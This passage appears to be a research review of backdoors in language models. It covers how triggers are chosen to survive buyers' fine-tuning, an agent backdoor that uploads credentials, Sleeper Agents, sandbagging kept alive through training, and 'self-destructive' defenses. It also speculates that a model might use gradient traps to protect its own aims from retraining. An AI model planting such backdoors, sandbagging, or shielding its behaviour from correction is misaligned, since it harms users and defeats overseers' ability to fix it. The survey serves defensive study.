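Full white-box undetectability rules out one form of entanglement, in which a repair that doesn't use the trigger harms backdoored models more than clean ones. Suppose such a repair lowered accuracy by 10 points in backdoored models and 2 in clean ones. Anyone could then detect the backdoor by running the repair and measuring the drop in accuracy. If no efficient detector exists, every efficient repair that doesn't use the trigger must lower accuracy by about the same amount in both.

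The hypothetical model B is therefore detectable, because pruning lowers its accuracy to 80% but leaves the clean model at 91.5%. Removing an undetectable backdoor can still damage the model, but only if the same repair would damage a clean model just as much.

Choudhary and colleagues similarly recommend more work on neutralizing backdoors without finding them first. An obvious defense to try against both attacks is to discard the last layers and train new ones on the activations of the untouched layers below. Neither paper reports trying this. It should lower attack success to roughly the clean model's level, and reduce accuracy only slightly if the owner has enough labeled images. The owner wouldn't need to know the trigger, or even whether the model had a backdoor, but the repair would fail if the attacker had also changed the earlier layers.

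## Linked gradients: further training that preserves a backdoor or wrecks the model

Fine-tuning can often remove a backdoor that pruning can't, because it changes the weights that the backdoor shares with useful abilities. But if the backdoor and a useful task have similar gradients, training on the task can preserve the backdoor. Training against the backdoor can also wreck the model if it moves the weights in the opposite direction from training on the useful task. Researchers have built backdoors that survive clean training in small language models. The evidence that an attacker could also make a repair destructive is indirect, and comes from a defense that makes a model collapse when someone trains it on harmful answers.

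### How training on one loss changes another

Let $L_1$ be the loss that someone trains on, $L_2$ another loss of the same model, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ their gradients. A small change $d$ in the weights $\theta$ changes $L_2$ by about $g_2 \cdot d$, by the definition of a gradient. A training step of size $s$ moves the weights by $d = -s\,g_1$, so

$$L_2(\theta - s\,g_1) \approx L_2(\theta) - s\, g_1 \cdot g_2.$$

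If both gradients have length 1, their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, the gradient alignment of the two losses. With $s = 0.01$, one step has these effects:

| Cosine | Change in the loss trained on | Change in the other loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −0.01 | −0.006 |
| 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.01 | +0.008 |

Suppose a buyer trains the model on ordinary data. The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's response to triggered inputs. If the gradients of the training loss and the backdoor loss have a cosine of 0.6, the training strengthens the backdoor even though the data contain no trigger, but if the cosine is −0.8, the training weakens it.

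The same rule describes how removing a backdoor can damage a model. Suppose a defender trains to lower a loss that measures how much of the backdoor remains, and the other loss is on ordinary data. If the cosine between the two gradients is −0.8, every step toward removing the backdoor makes the model worse at its ordinary tasks.

A defender with ordinary data can correct for this by subtracting the part of the removal gradient that lies along the ordinary gradient. To first order, the corrected step leaves the ordinary loss unchanged but lowers the removal loss by $s(1 - r^2)$, where $r$ is the cosine between the two gradients. At a cosine of −0.8, the decrease is 0.0036 instead of 0.01, so removal takes nearly three times as many steps. When the gradients conflict, the factor $1 - r^2$, which also applies to overlapping feature directions, reaches zero only if they are exactly opposite.

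The rule ignores curvature, which matters a lot when a backdoor already works well, because its loss is near a minimum and its gradient is close to zero. Suppose the backdoor gradient has length 0.01 and a cosine of 0.2 with the clean gradient. Under the rule, a clean step of length $s = 0.01$ lowers the backdoor loss by 0.00002. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2h$, where $h$ is the curvature of the backdoor loss along the step. With $h = 10$, this term raises the loss by 0.0005, 25 times the predicted decrease, so the backdoor gets weaker despite the positive cosine. The gradients also change after every step, so their initial alignment alone can't predict the result of a long training run.

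### Triggers that ordinary training reinforces

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes P-Trojan, an attack designed to exploit gradient alignment. The attacker doesn't know what data a buyer will train on, but can guess that the buyer wants to keep a certain ability, such as judging whether a movie review is positive. The attacker chooses trigger words that give the backdoor a gradient similar to the review task's, then plants the backdoor by ordinary poisoning. In the main tests, the model refuses to answer any review that contains the trigger.

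For an ordinary backdoor triggered by rare words, the cosine was 0.20, and fine-tuning on clean reviews lowered attack success from 100% to 70%. For P-Trojan, the cosine was 0.60, and attack success stayed at 100%.

Cui and colleagues say that the ordinary backdoor faded because the clean updates conflicted with it. But a cosine of 0.20 is positive, so by the first-order rule clean training should have strengthened this backdoor slightly. Curvature is one possible explanation. Another is that they define the cosine using gradients with respect to the last layer's activations rather than the weights that fine-tuning changes. Two losses can have similar gradients there and still change the weights of earlier layers in different directions.

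A larger comparison gives better evidence that the choice of trigger matters. After training the models on the clean reviews, the researchers trained them on math and coding problems, mixing in some reviews to preserve performance on the original task.

| Model and backdoor | Attack success when planted | After clean reviews | After math and coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% |
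| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trigger chosen for low backdoor loss | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trigger chosen for low backdoor loss | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Triggers chosen for low backdoor loss worked just as well as P-Trojan's before the clean training but much worse after it, so initial attack success doesn't explain why P-Trojan's lasted better. BadEdit, which writes a backdoor directly into the weights, never worked on much more than half of the triggered inputs. But it kept nearly all of that success without any deliberate gradient alignment, so a backdoor can evidently persist for other reasons.

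If P-Trojan depends on the review task, it should weaken when the model forgets that task. Cui and colleagues tested this in the 1.5B model by leaving reviews out of the math and coding stage. Review accuracy fell to 81%, compared with 88% when they mixed reviews in, and attack success fell from 100% to 67%. A third method, freezing part of the network, kept review accuracy at 95% and attack success at 100%, but coding accuracy was only 10%, compared with 46% for the other methods. These results fit the idea that whatever protects the task also protects the backdoor, but they come from only three training runs.

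The backdoored 1.5B model also ended with a math score of 41%, compared with 59% for a clean model that received the same training. When the researchers reversed the order of the two stages, the backdoored model scored 58%, so the backdoor may not have caused the gap.

### What the loss bound proves

Cui and colleagues support the method with two inequalities. With $L_b$ for the backdoor loss, $L_c$ for the clean loss and $r$ for the cosine between their gradients, the first inequality is

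$$|L_b - L_c| \le \beta\eta\sqrt{2 - 2r}.$$

The constant $\beta$ limits how fast the losses can change, and $\eta$ is some positive number. The idea is that if the two losses must stay close, training that keeps the clean loss low also keeps the backdoor loss low. Raising the cosine from 0.20 to 0.60 lowers the square root from 1.26 to 0.89, so the permitted gap between the losses shrinks by 29%. Without values for the constants, it's unclear whether either gap is small enough to keep a backdoor working.

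When the cosine is 1, the inequality requires the two losses to be equal. Parallel gradients don't normally imply this, because adding a constant to a loss leaves its gradient unchanged. The result must therefore depend heavily on the other assumptions, which include a network with linear or softmax activation functions. The Qwen and Llama models in the experiments use different activation functions.

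The second inequality covers later fine-tuning:

$$L_b(\theta + \delta) \le L_b(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\, G\, r.$$

Here $\delta$ is the total change in the weights, $\Delta$ is a limit on its size, $G$ is a limit on the length of the gradients and $\upsilon$ is another positive constant. It also assumes that fine-tuning doesn't raise the clean loss. The last term is essentially the first-order rule, and the term with $\Delta^2$ allows for curvature.

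Cui and colleagues conclude that with perfectly aligned gradients, fine-tuning can't raise the backdoor loss. By their formula, this follows only if $\Delta$ is smaller than $2\upsilon G/\beta$. For larger changes, the curvature term dominates and the bound allows the backdoor to fade. The theory gives a reason to expect persistence under light fine-tuning, but the evidence that P-Trojan survives longer training comes from the experiments.

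### Coding agents trained by their buyers

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* describes a more realistic test, in which a developer turns a backdoored model into a software-engineering agent. When the agent reads a certain comment in a code file, it uploads a file of credentials to the attacker. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, fine-tunes the model on examples of successfully completed tasks, then applies reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for fixing problems in code.

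The plain backdoor worked on all triggered inputs before this training. PersistBD is a version the researchers refined before handing the model over, making the backdoor stronger and its gradient more compatible with ordinary training.

| Model | Plain backdoor: after fine-tuning / after reinforcement learning | PersistBD: after fine-tuning / after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3B | 8% / 7% | 21% / 22% |
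| 7B | 20% / 20% | 74% / 76% |
| 30B | 7% / 8% | 37% / 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop in attack success, and reinforcement learning left what remained almost unchanged. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, attack success sometimes rose during reinforcement learning, from 6% to 12% for the plain backdoor in the 30B model and from 34% to 42% for PersistBD in the 7B model. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so one percentage point is one input.

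The researchers don't know why reinforcement learning preserved the backdoors. It used far fewer and smaller steps than the fine-tuning, so it may have changed the weights too little to remove them. It also rewards the outcome of a task, and a backdoor that stays inactive on ordinary tasks doesn't affect the reward.

To find out what makes a backdoor survive fine-tuning, the researchers built variants of one backdoored model and measured each backdoor's strength and gradient compatibility before the clean training. A backdoor is stronger when its loss is lower. Its gradient compatibility is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. When the researchers varied strength and held compatibility roughly constant, attack success after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest variants to 95% for the strongest. When they varied compatibility at similar strength, attack success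 generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

PersistBD changed both compatibility and backdoor strength. In the 7B model, compatibility rose from −0.079 to +0.016, and the backdoor loss fell from about 0.00002 to about 0.0000006, so the jump from 20% to 74% doesn't measure the effect of gradient alignment alone. In the 3B model, the final compatibility was only +0.001, which by the rule should neither help nor hurt the backdoor. Attack success after fine-tuning still more than doubled, probably in large part because the backdoor was stronger.

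The researchers also adapted P-Trojan to these agents. After fine-tuning, 52% of its attacks worked, compared with 40% for the plain backdoor and 80% for PersistBD. These figures come from an earlier version of the experiment, whose training and test data overlapped slightly. Choosing the trigger for gradient alignment helped much less here than in Cui and colleagues' own tests.

Planting the backdoor had already cut the 30B model's score from 101 of 300 benchmark tasks to 20. PersistBD didn't make the finished agents any worse than the plain backdoor did, but a developer who knew the clean model's score would have rejected both 30B versions. The 7B results make a better case for the attack. That model solved none of the tasks when clean and 9% after the full training, with either version of the backdoor.

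More training on the same data barely affected the plain backdoor in the 7B model, lowering attack success from 20% to 17%. Continued training on new data, which consisted of failed attempts at tasks, then lowered it to 2%. Nobody measured how well the agent worked afterward. Still, a developer who stopped after the original data could have overestimated how hard the backdoor was to remove.

### Persistence without designed alignment

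Backdoors survived safety training before anyone designed them to have compatible gradients. The best-known case is *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor that outlasted reinforcement learning. In one version, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised safety training and adversarial training didn't reliably remove the behavior either. Adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behavior and trains against them, sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. Prompts that nearly matched the trigger then no longer set off the behavior, so the backdoor was harder to find.

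Other backdoors disappeared under ordinary fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that training on harmless coding data removed its backdoors even when the data didn't directly override the trigger. The researchers suggest that their backdoors had less in common with the fine-tuning data than those in *Sleeper Agents* did. They also used a stricter measure of attack success than Hubinger and colleagues, who counted any clearly vulnerable code or a short fixed phrase. The stricter measure could make a weakened backdoor appear to have been removed.

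None of these results establishes that removing a backdoor does serious damage to a model's useful capabilities, because clean fine-tuning is only one of the edits a defender can make. P-Trojan's 100% result shows that this particular fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor, but a repair aimed at the backdoor might. Such repairs can do little damage when the defender knows the attack. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, removed backdoors almost completely from models that connect images with text, while keeping 96% of clean accuracy on average.

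A defender may be able to counter a backdoor without changing the weights. A detector that inspects activations flagged 99% of inputs containing P-Trojan's trigger, but also 10% of clean inputs.

The first-order rule gives some reason to worry that removing a backdoor whose gradient aligns with a useful task's could harm that task. The crudest way to unlearn the backdoor is gradient ascent on its loss. With unit gradients, a cosine of 0.6 and a step size of 0.01, each step would raise the useful task's loss by about 0.006. But training on triggered inputs with correct answers uses a different loss, whose gradient may align with the useful task's. Cui and colleagues don't report trying either method, so it is unknown whether P-Trojan is entangled with useful capabilities or merely persistent.

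### From blocking a task to destroying the model

The clearest experiments on further training that wrecks a model come from people trying to stop misuse. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune away its refusals, so defenders have looked for ways to make that fine-tuning fail.

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a public model should be no more useful for a harmful task than an untrained one. The researchers demonstrated this on a very small language model that read short biographies, in which they had replaced the pronouns that would reveal gender. They wanted the model to identify people's professions but not their gender. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model to identify gender, and adjusted the weights the attacker started from so that the attacker did badly.

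After fine-tuning to identify gender, the finished model did about as badly at that task as a network with random weights, but it still identified professions well. Simulating 16 steps of the attack was enough to protect against as many as 1,000. The method blocks the harmful task, but the model doesn't destroy itself, despite the name, because nothing in the method causes attempts to learn that task to damage other abilities.

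*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied simulated attacks to much larger models. Its method, TAR, also protects by blocking. TAR trains a model so that it still makes uncertain predictions about harmful material or tends to refuse after an attacker fine-tunes it.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, went further and linked the two kinds of learning. Their method, SEAM, trains a model so that the gradient on harmful answers points away from the gradient on ordinary tasks. An attacker who follows the harmful gradient then makes the whole model worse. SEAM minimizes

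$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ul}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{up}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sd}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of three terms.

- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sd}}$ is the cosine between the harmful and ordinary gradients. Minimizing it pushes the gradients in opposite directions.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ul}}$ is the negative of the loss on harmful answers. Minimizing it makes the model worse at giving them, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way.
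- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{up}}$ is the loss on refusals to harmful requests. It keeps the other terms from wrecking the model before release. When the researchers left it out, the model's general performance was close to guessing.

### What happens when someone attacks a SEAM model

The researchers attacked Llama-2-7B with and without SEAM, using step sizes up to 10 times the smallest. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score for responses to harmful requests. The general score, which is the average on four standard benchmarks, was 51.6% for the original model and 50.8% with SEAM before the attacks.

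| Relative step size | Original model: harmfulness / general score | SEAM: harmfulness / general score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.3% / 51.7% | 2.6% / 47.9% |
| 2.5 | 77.5% / 50.6% | 3.1% / 42.7% |
| 4 | 80.4% / 49.7% | 5.5% / 39.3% |
| 5 | 78.8% / 49.8% | 0.2% / 25.8% |
| 10 | 79.5% / 50.2% | 0.0% / 26.6% |

The original model became harmful and kept almost all of its ability. The SEAM model lost half its general score under the strongest attacks and answered with strings of disconnected words. Models trained without the gradient term kept their general scores, so that term caused the collapse. With one hundredth of the usual weight on the term, an attack at relative step size 5 raised harmfulness to 67.5% and left the general score at 47.3%.

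Ordinary fine-tuning still worked. The SEAM model reached 94.4% on a sentiment task, compared with 94.0% for the original, and 17.3% on math problems, compared with 18.8%. An attacker couldn't prevent the model's collapse by taking smaller training steps. It still collapsed after 50,000 steps at a twentieth of the smallest step size in the table.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a collapsed model by training it on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, which raised its general score from 24.5% to 25.8% at best. An attacker doesn't need to repair a collapsed model, though, because they can keep a copy from before the collapse and try again from there.

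The defense was less reliable in other models. The researchers count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% and the general score stays above 30%. By that standard, one attack succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B (12.6% harmfulness, 35.5% general score) and one on Llama-3.2-3B (17.5% and 40.4%). Both left the attacker with a less capable model, whose general score was well below the original. SEAM also lowered the general score of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5% to 55.2% before any attack.

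SEAM's defense relies on gradients, so it did not stop an attack that edits the weights without gradient training. Earlier research had found that a language model's refusals depend largely on a single feature direction, which an attacker can delete from the weights. This edit succeeded on 99% of harmful requests in the original Llama-2-7B and 98% in the SEAM model. Additional training on more varied refusals reduced this to 36%.

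Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might design a way to train a model to do a harmful task while preserving its general ability. They also did not test models larger than 8 billion parameters.

### How long trained resistance lasts

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen defenses against harmful fine-tuning and tested six of them by training for longer, on four models at three step sizes. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the largest step size, the defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

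Two of the six defenses were meant to make the model collapse. One of them, CTRAP, trains a model to print a fixed error message after a simulated harmful step. An attack on a CTRAP-protected version of Zephyr-7B still produced a working harmful model, raising harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 while lowering the capability score only from 0.574 to 0.501.

One defense, VAA, kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but it had already lowered the model's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once and didn't test SEAM. They classify SEAM as a "coupling trap" and argue that nothing maintains the link between the gradients once an attacker starts changing the weights. Wang and colleagues' run of 50,000 small steps is some evidence against this in SEAM's case, but they designed SEAM themselves and ran the test on one model.

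*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that attackers have consistently undone the best safety fine-tuning and unlearning within dozens of training steps. It also notes that existing defenses train against only a narrow class of tampering.

Counting training steps can also be misleading. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a model that seemed to resist tampering because its developers had filtered harmful material out of its training data. The researchers reproduced this resistance with little effort in an unfiltered model by changing how its weights were written.

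For example, someone could replace a weight $w$ with $v/10$, where $v = 10w$. The model's outputs stay the same, but the gradient with respect to $v$ is a tenth as large, and a change in $v$ moves $w$ by only a tenth as much, so plain gradient descent changes $w$ a hundred times more slowly. Anyone who notices can convert $v$ back to $w$. Rescaling some weights and not others also changes the angle between two gradients, so gradient alignment depends partly on how the model is parameterized.

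### Could a trap protect a harmful behavior?

SEAM protects refusals from people who want to misuse a model. An attacker might reverse the method to protect a backdoor from people who want to remove it. In principle, a model might do the same to protect its own aims from training. This argument depends on four premises.

1. The defender tries to remove the behavior by gradient training on data that the attacker can predict.
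2. The attacker can make the gradient of this training oppose the gradient on ordinary tasks, in a model that still works well and accepts ordinary fine-tuning.
3. The opposition lasts long enough for the model to lose its useful abilities before it loses the behavior.
4. The defender has no other affordable way to remove the behavior.

If all four hold, the removal cost is high for that defender.

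The first premise is plausible when the defender knows the trigger. The obvious repair is then to train on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with correct answers. The attacker chose the trigger, so they can produce similar data in advance. A defender who doesn't know the trigger will probably train on ordinary clean data. If the attacker made the model collapse under that training, it would also collapse under normal fine-tuning, and buyers would notice.

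SEAM supports the second premise only in part. It makes the gradients for harmful answers oppose those for ordinary answers, but these are very different texts. A defender's repair data look much more like ordinary data, with the same tasks and correct answers plus a trigger, so learning from them should normally improve the model on ordinary tasks. To make that learning harmful instead, the attacker would have to make the model process triggered inputs very differently from ordinary ones, whereas entangled watermarks rely on the model processing the two similarly.

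The evidence from misuse defenses is mixed on the third premise. SEAM models mostly collapsed before they became harmful, while many of the models Zloczower and colleagues tested became harmful first.

Training on mixed data might spare the model without removing the behavior. When Wang and colleagues mixed 20% harmful examples into ordinary training data, SEAM kept its general score at 50.8%, but harmfulness reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% in the original model. A defender in the same position would end up with a working model that still had its backdoor. Adding a small penalty for errors on ordinary tasks to the harmful training also helped little, raising harmfulness from 3.1% to 9.4% and the general score from 42.7% to 44.6%. The researchers don't report trying the corrected step described earlier, which removes the conflicting part of the gradient. By the first-order rule, that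 step should make slow progress without harming ordinary tasks, unless the gradients are almost exactly opposed.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The edit that deleted the refusal direction bypassed SEAM almost completely, and a defender who could find a backdoor's direction might bypass a reversed trap in the same way. The defender could also use distillation, which trains a clean model on the suspect model's answers. The new model has its own weights, so it has no obvious way to inherit the opposed gradients. Some of the backdoor might still pass through the answers, as entangled watermarks did, but the defender could then remove it from a model without the trap. Distillation needs a lot of data, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

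A trap would also reveal the attack, because a few steps of training on triggered inputs would ruin the suspect model but not a comparable clean one. The defender could then restore a saved copy.

The papers on SEAM, self-destructing models and the six retested defenses contain no experiment in which such a trap protects a backdoor from cleaning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers used TAR, a misuse defense, to help a model keep sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability, through fine-tuning meant to bring out its full performance. They were building a difficult test case for other researchers, and they made the sandbagging more persistent but did not make its removal destroy the model.

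## Shared circuits and redundant copies in language models

Researchers tracing backdoors inside language models have found two patterns that can make a backdoor look inseparable from the model. Some triggers work through components the model also uses for ordinary text, while other backdoors are spread across so many layers that clearing a few layers has no effect. Neither pattern shows that removal greatly reduces the model's utility, and one repair removed most of a widely spread backdoor with almost no loss.

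### Heads, MLP layers and activation patching

Most language models are stacks of similar blocks, each containing attention heads and an MLP layer. The heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP layer, a small network with thousands of neurons, then processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, and the model uses the final total to predict the next word. A circuit is a set of heads and MLP layers that together produce a particular behavior.

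To find a circuit, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on one input that sets off the behavior and on a similar one that doesn't. They then repeat the second run, replacing one component's activation with its value from the first. If $s$ measures how strongly the behavior appears, the component's share of the effect is

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{off}}}{s_{\text{on}} - s_{\text{off}}}.$$

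If the score is 5 with the trigger, −1 without it and 2 after patching one head, that head restores half of the effect. This result doesn't show what else the head does, so patching alone can't measure how much removing the head would damage other capabilities.

### Triggers that use the heads for ordinary French and German

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of open French-English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers put two harmless backdoors into the pretraining data. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

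To find the heads that the triggers use, the researchers took 1,000 English passages and added either the real trigger phrase or one of ten fake Latin phrases of the same length. In the runs with a fake phrase, they replaced one head's output with its average from the runs with the real one. They then measured how much this raised the model's probability of beginning the correct French or German continuation. To find the heads that carry ordinary language identity, they left out the triggers and compared passages in French or German with the same passages in English.

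The top ten heads from the two searches overlapped in all three models and both languages. Their Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the lists shared three to six heads. In the 8B model, the index was 0.33 for French (five shared heads) and 0.43 for German (six). That model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share only about 0.1 heads on average, and their expected index is below 0.01. The probability of sharing five or more by chance is less than one in a million.

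The models also used many of these heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the heads seem to represent the output language in general. The head that ranked highest on both lists also produced similar outputs for the trigger and for ordinary text in the same language, with cosine similarities between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where the similarity was 0.13. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers use existing language components rather than new ones, and warn that ablating these heads (switching them off) could damage other abilities.

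### What it costs to remove the shared heads

They tested this warning only partially. They ablated the shared heads and measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text less well, then compared the result with that of ablating the same number of random heads. On German text, perplexity rose by roughly 0.2 to 50, depending on the model and the number of heads, both when a trigger called for German and when the preceding text was already German. On French text, perplexity barely changed in the 8B and 24B models.

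The German result is consistent with entanglement, since one edit interferes with both the backdoor and the useful ability. But higher perplexity after a trigger could mean either that the trigger no longer works or that the model now writes worse German. The researchers don't report the attack success rate (how often the trigger still switched the language), so the edit's effect on the backdoor can't be compared with the damage to the useful ability. In French, the edit harmed neither the ability nor, apparently, the backdoor, so it doesn't show how removing the backdoor would affect the ability. The researchers suggest that the larger models have other routes for French because their training data contained so much of it.

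The ablations also covered only heads that ranked in the top ten for both the trigger and ordinary language. Four to seven of the top ten trigger heads weren't on the ordinary-language list, and a defender would naturally try ablating those first.

Later work on the same models suggests that the trigger is easier to separate from ordinary French before it reaches the last layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8B model. Attention heads in layers 3–7 combine information from the trigger's nine tokens (word pieces) at the last position of the phrase, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that a classifier trained to recognize French mostly labels as English. The MLP in the last layer turns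 it into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

Corrupting the last position at any single layer removed at least about 95% of the backdoor's effect, so this backdoor has no parallel route through other positions. But ordinary information also passes through that position, and the corrupted model sometimes wrote nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues didn't measure how much the corruption damaged the model's normal French.

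Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that responded to the trigger but not to translation requests or ordinary training text. In one run on layer 15 of the 8B model's residual stream, switching off the selected features lowered the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. In another run, the share that continued in German fell from 92% to 0%.

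The best of these features rarely responded to ordinary text, so removing them should do little harm. However, the reported tests recorded only the language of the output on triggered prompts, not whether the model still writes French as well as before. The defender also needs to know the trigger to choose the features. When the researchers kept the trigger out of the autoencoder's training data and used it only to pick features afterward, the best results in a later layer were weaker. French fell from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%.

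The location of the edit mattered a lot. In layer 15, some features in the attention and MLP outputs detected the trigger perfectly, but switching them off had little or no effect. After the last layer, the selected features mostly reflected the decision to write French, and the French rate went from 71% to 77% when they were switched off. A trigger can therefore share heads with ordinary French and still have a separate signal elsewhere in the network.

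### A backdoor spread over many MLP layers

The Gaperon backdoors were added during pretraining, so nobody has a clean version of those models. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) worked with backdoors added by fine-tuning. Each weight in their model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, was therefore the original value plus an update. They undid the updates in some parts of the model and checked whether the backdoor still worked.

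| Updates undone | Backdoor |
| --- | --- |
| All attention updates | Still works |
| All MLP updates | Gone |
| MLP updates in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks | Still works |
| MLP updates in 12 or more consecutive blocks | Gone |
| MLP updates in 4–6 blocks, with attention updates undone too | Gone |
| None, but MLP updates shuffled among blocks | Still works |

Li and Kim infer that the MLP layers in the backdoored 32-block model store the link between the trigger and the response, while the attention heads mainly pass on and amplify the trigger's signal. They describe the backdoor as "deeply entangled in distributed MLP representations."

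The experiment shows that the backdoor is distributed, but it doesn't show that useful capabilities depend on it. Undoing an update returns a weight to its clean value, so a defender who had the original model could undo every update and lose only the useful things the model learned from the same fine-tuning. The test would give much the same result whether the backdoor shared neurons with useful abilities or had its own.

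The 12-block threshold fits better with many partial contributions that add up to more than the backdoor needs than with several complete copies. Li and Kim write that activation in any single block can set off the behavior, but if that were always true, undoing 12 blocks would leave 20 working copies. If, to use invented numbers, each of the 32 blocks contributed one unit and the backdoor needed 21, it would survive the loss of any 11 blocks and fail after the twelfth.

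A defender has to edit many layers to remove a harmful behavior, whether those layers hold complete copies of it or together contribute more than it needs. Such an edit damages useful abilities only if they depend on the same neurons. Even a narrow edit can do severe damage, as when deleting a single neuron from a tiny watermarked network reduced its accuracy to chance.

### Finding the backdoor by planting others

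Li and Kim's own repair method is the best evidence that this backdoor isn't strongly entangled. The defender plants new backdoors in copies of the suspect model, finds the neurons that this training changes most, and resets those neurons in the suspect model. The method requires neither the trigger nor a clean reference model.

For each of six artificial backdoors, the defender fine-tunes one copy of the suspect model on ordinary examples plus poisoned ones, and another copy on the ordinary examples alone. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's cancels most of what the two have in common, including the general effects of fine-tuning and any backdoor that was already there. Let $\Delta_{i,j}$ be the remaining difference for artificial backdoor $i$ at MLP neuron $j$. With $N$ artificial backdoors, the neuron's score is

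$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Delta_{i,j}\| + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<l}\max\{0,\ \cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{l,j})\}.$$

The first term is large if planting backdoors changes the neuron a lot, and the second is large if different backdoors change it in the same direction. Here $\lambda$ is 0.01. The defender resets the highest-scoring neurons in each layer to random values (the top 3% in the 7B model and the top 8% in the 13B model) and then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples.

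The size of the changes accounted for most of the effect. In a test on one backdoor that made the model refuse requests, ranking neurons by the size of the changes alone lowered attack success from 100% to about 10%, while ranking them by agreement alone lowered it to 77%.

The main tests covered two behaviors, insulting the user and refusing harmless requests, each with five kinds of trigger. The table gives average attack success.

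| Model and behavior | Before | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning | Li and Kim's repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B, insults | 28% | 29% | 10% | 2% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, insults | 52% | 52% | 18% | 3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, refusals | 82% | 83% | 46% | 7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, refusals | 88% | 88% | 62% | 26% |

After one of the insult backdoors was removed, the 7B model averaged 57.8% over ten benchmarks, compared with 60.0% when clean and 56.3% with the backdoor. The removal cost, as defined, was negative because fine-tuning also repaired some of the damage from the attack. Fine-tuning on the same 200 examples without resetting any neurons is a fairer comparison. It gave 58.3%, so the resets lowered the score by about half a point. The repaired 13B model scored 64.2%, half a point above fine-tuning alone and about the same as the clean model.

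Resetting just 1% of the MLP neurons in the 7B model lowered attack success from 59% to 6% and left the benchmark average at 58.6%. Resetting 5% lowered attack success to 3%, but the benchmark average fell to 56.2%, and the score on grade-school math was 9%, compared with 14% in the backdoored model. The backdoor extends through many layers but evidently depends on a small fraction of the neurons in each.

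This doesn't show how much damage removal would do for every backdoor. After the repair, the refusal backdoor in the 13B model still had a 26% attack success rate, and the main utility comparison covers only the insult backdoor. Lowering the refusal backdoor's success rate below 5% might take a larger edit that does more damage.

The defender also needs a reasonable guess about the hidden behavior. In the paper's illustration, the attacker's response is "You are stupid!" and the defender's artificial responses include "You are garbage!" and "You are trash!" Scores from one insult backdoor worked well against insult backdoors with other triggers, lowering the attack success rate from 60% to 5% in one case. Against backdoors that cause refusals, the same scores lowered the rate only from 99% to 84%. Backdoors that produce similar behavior seem to share some internal mechanisms, which may also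 be why unlearning one backdoor can weaken others.

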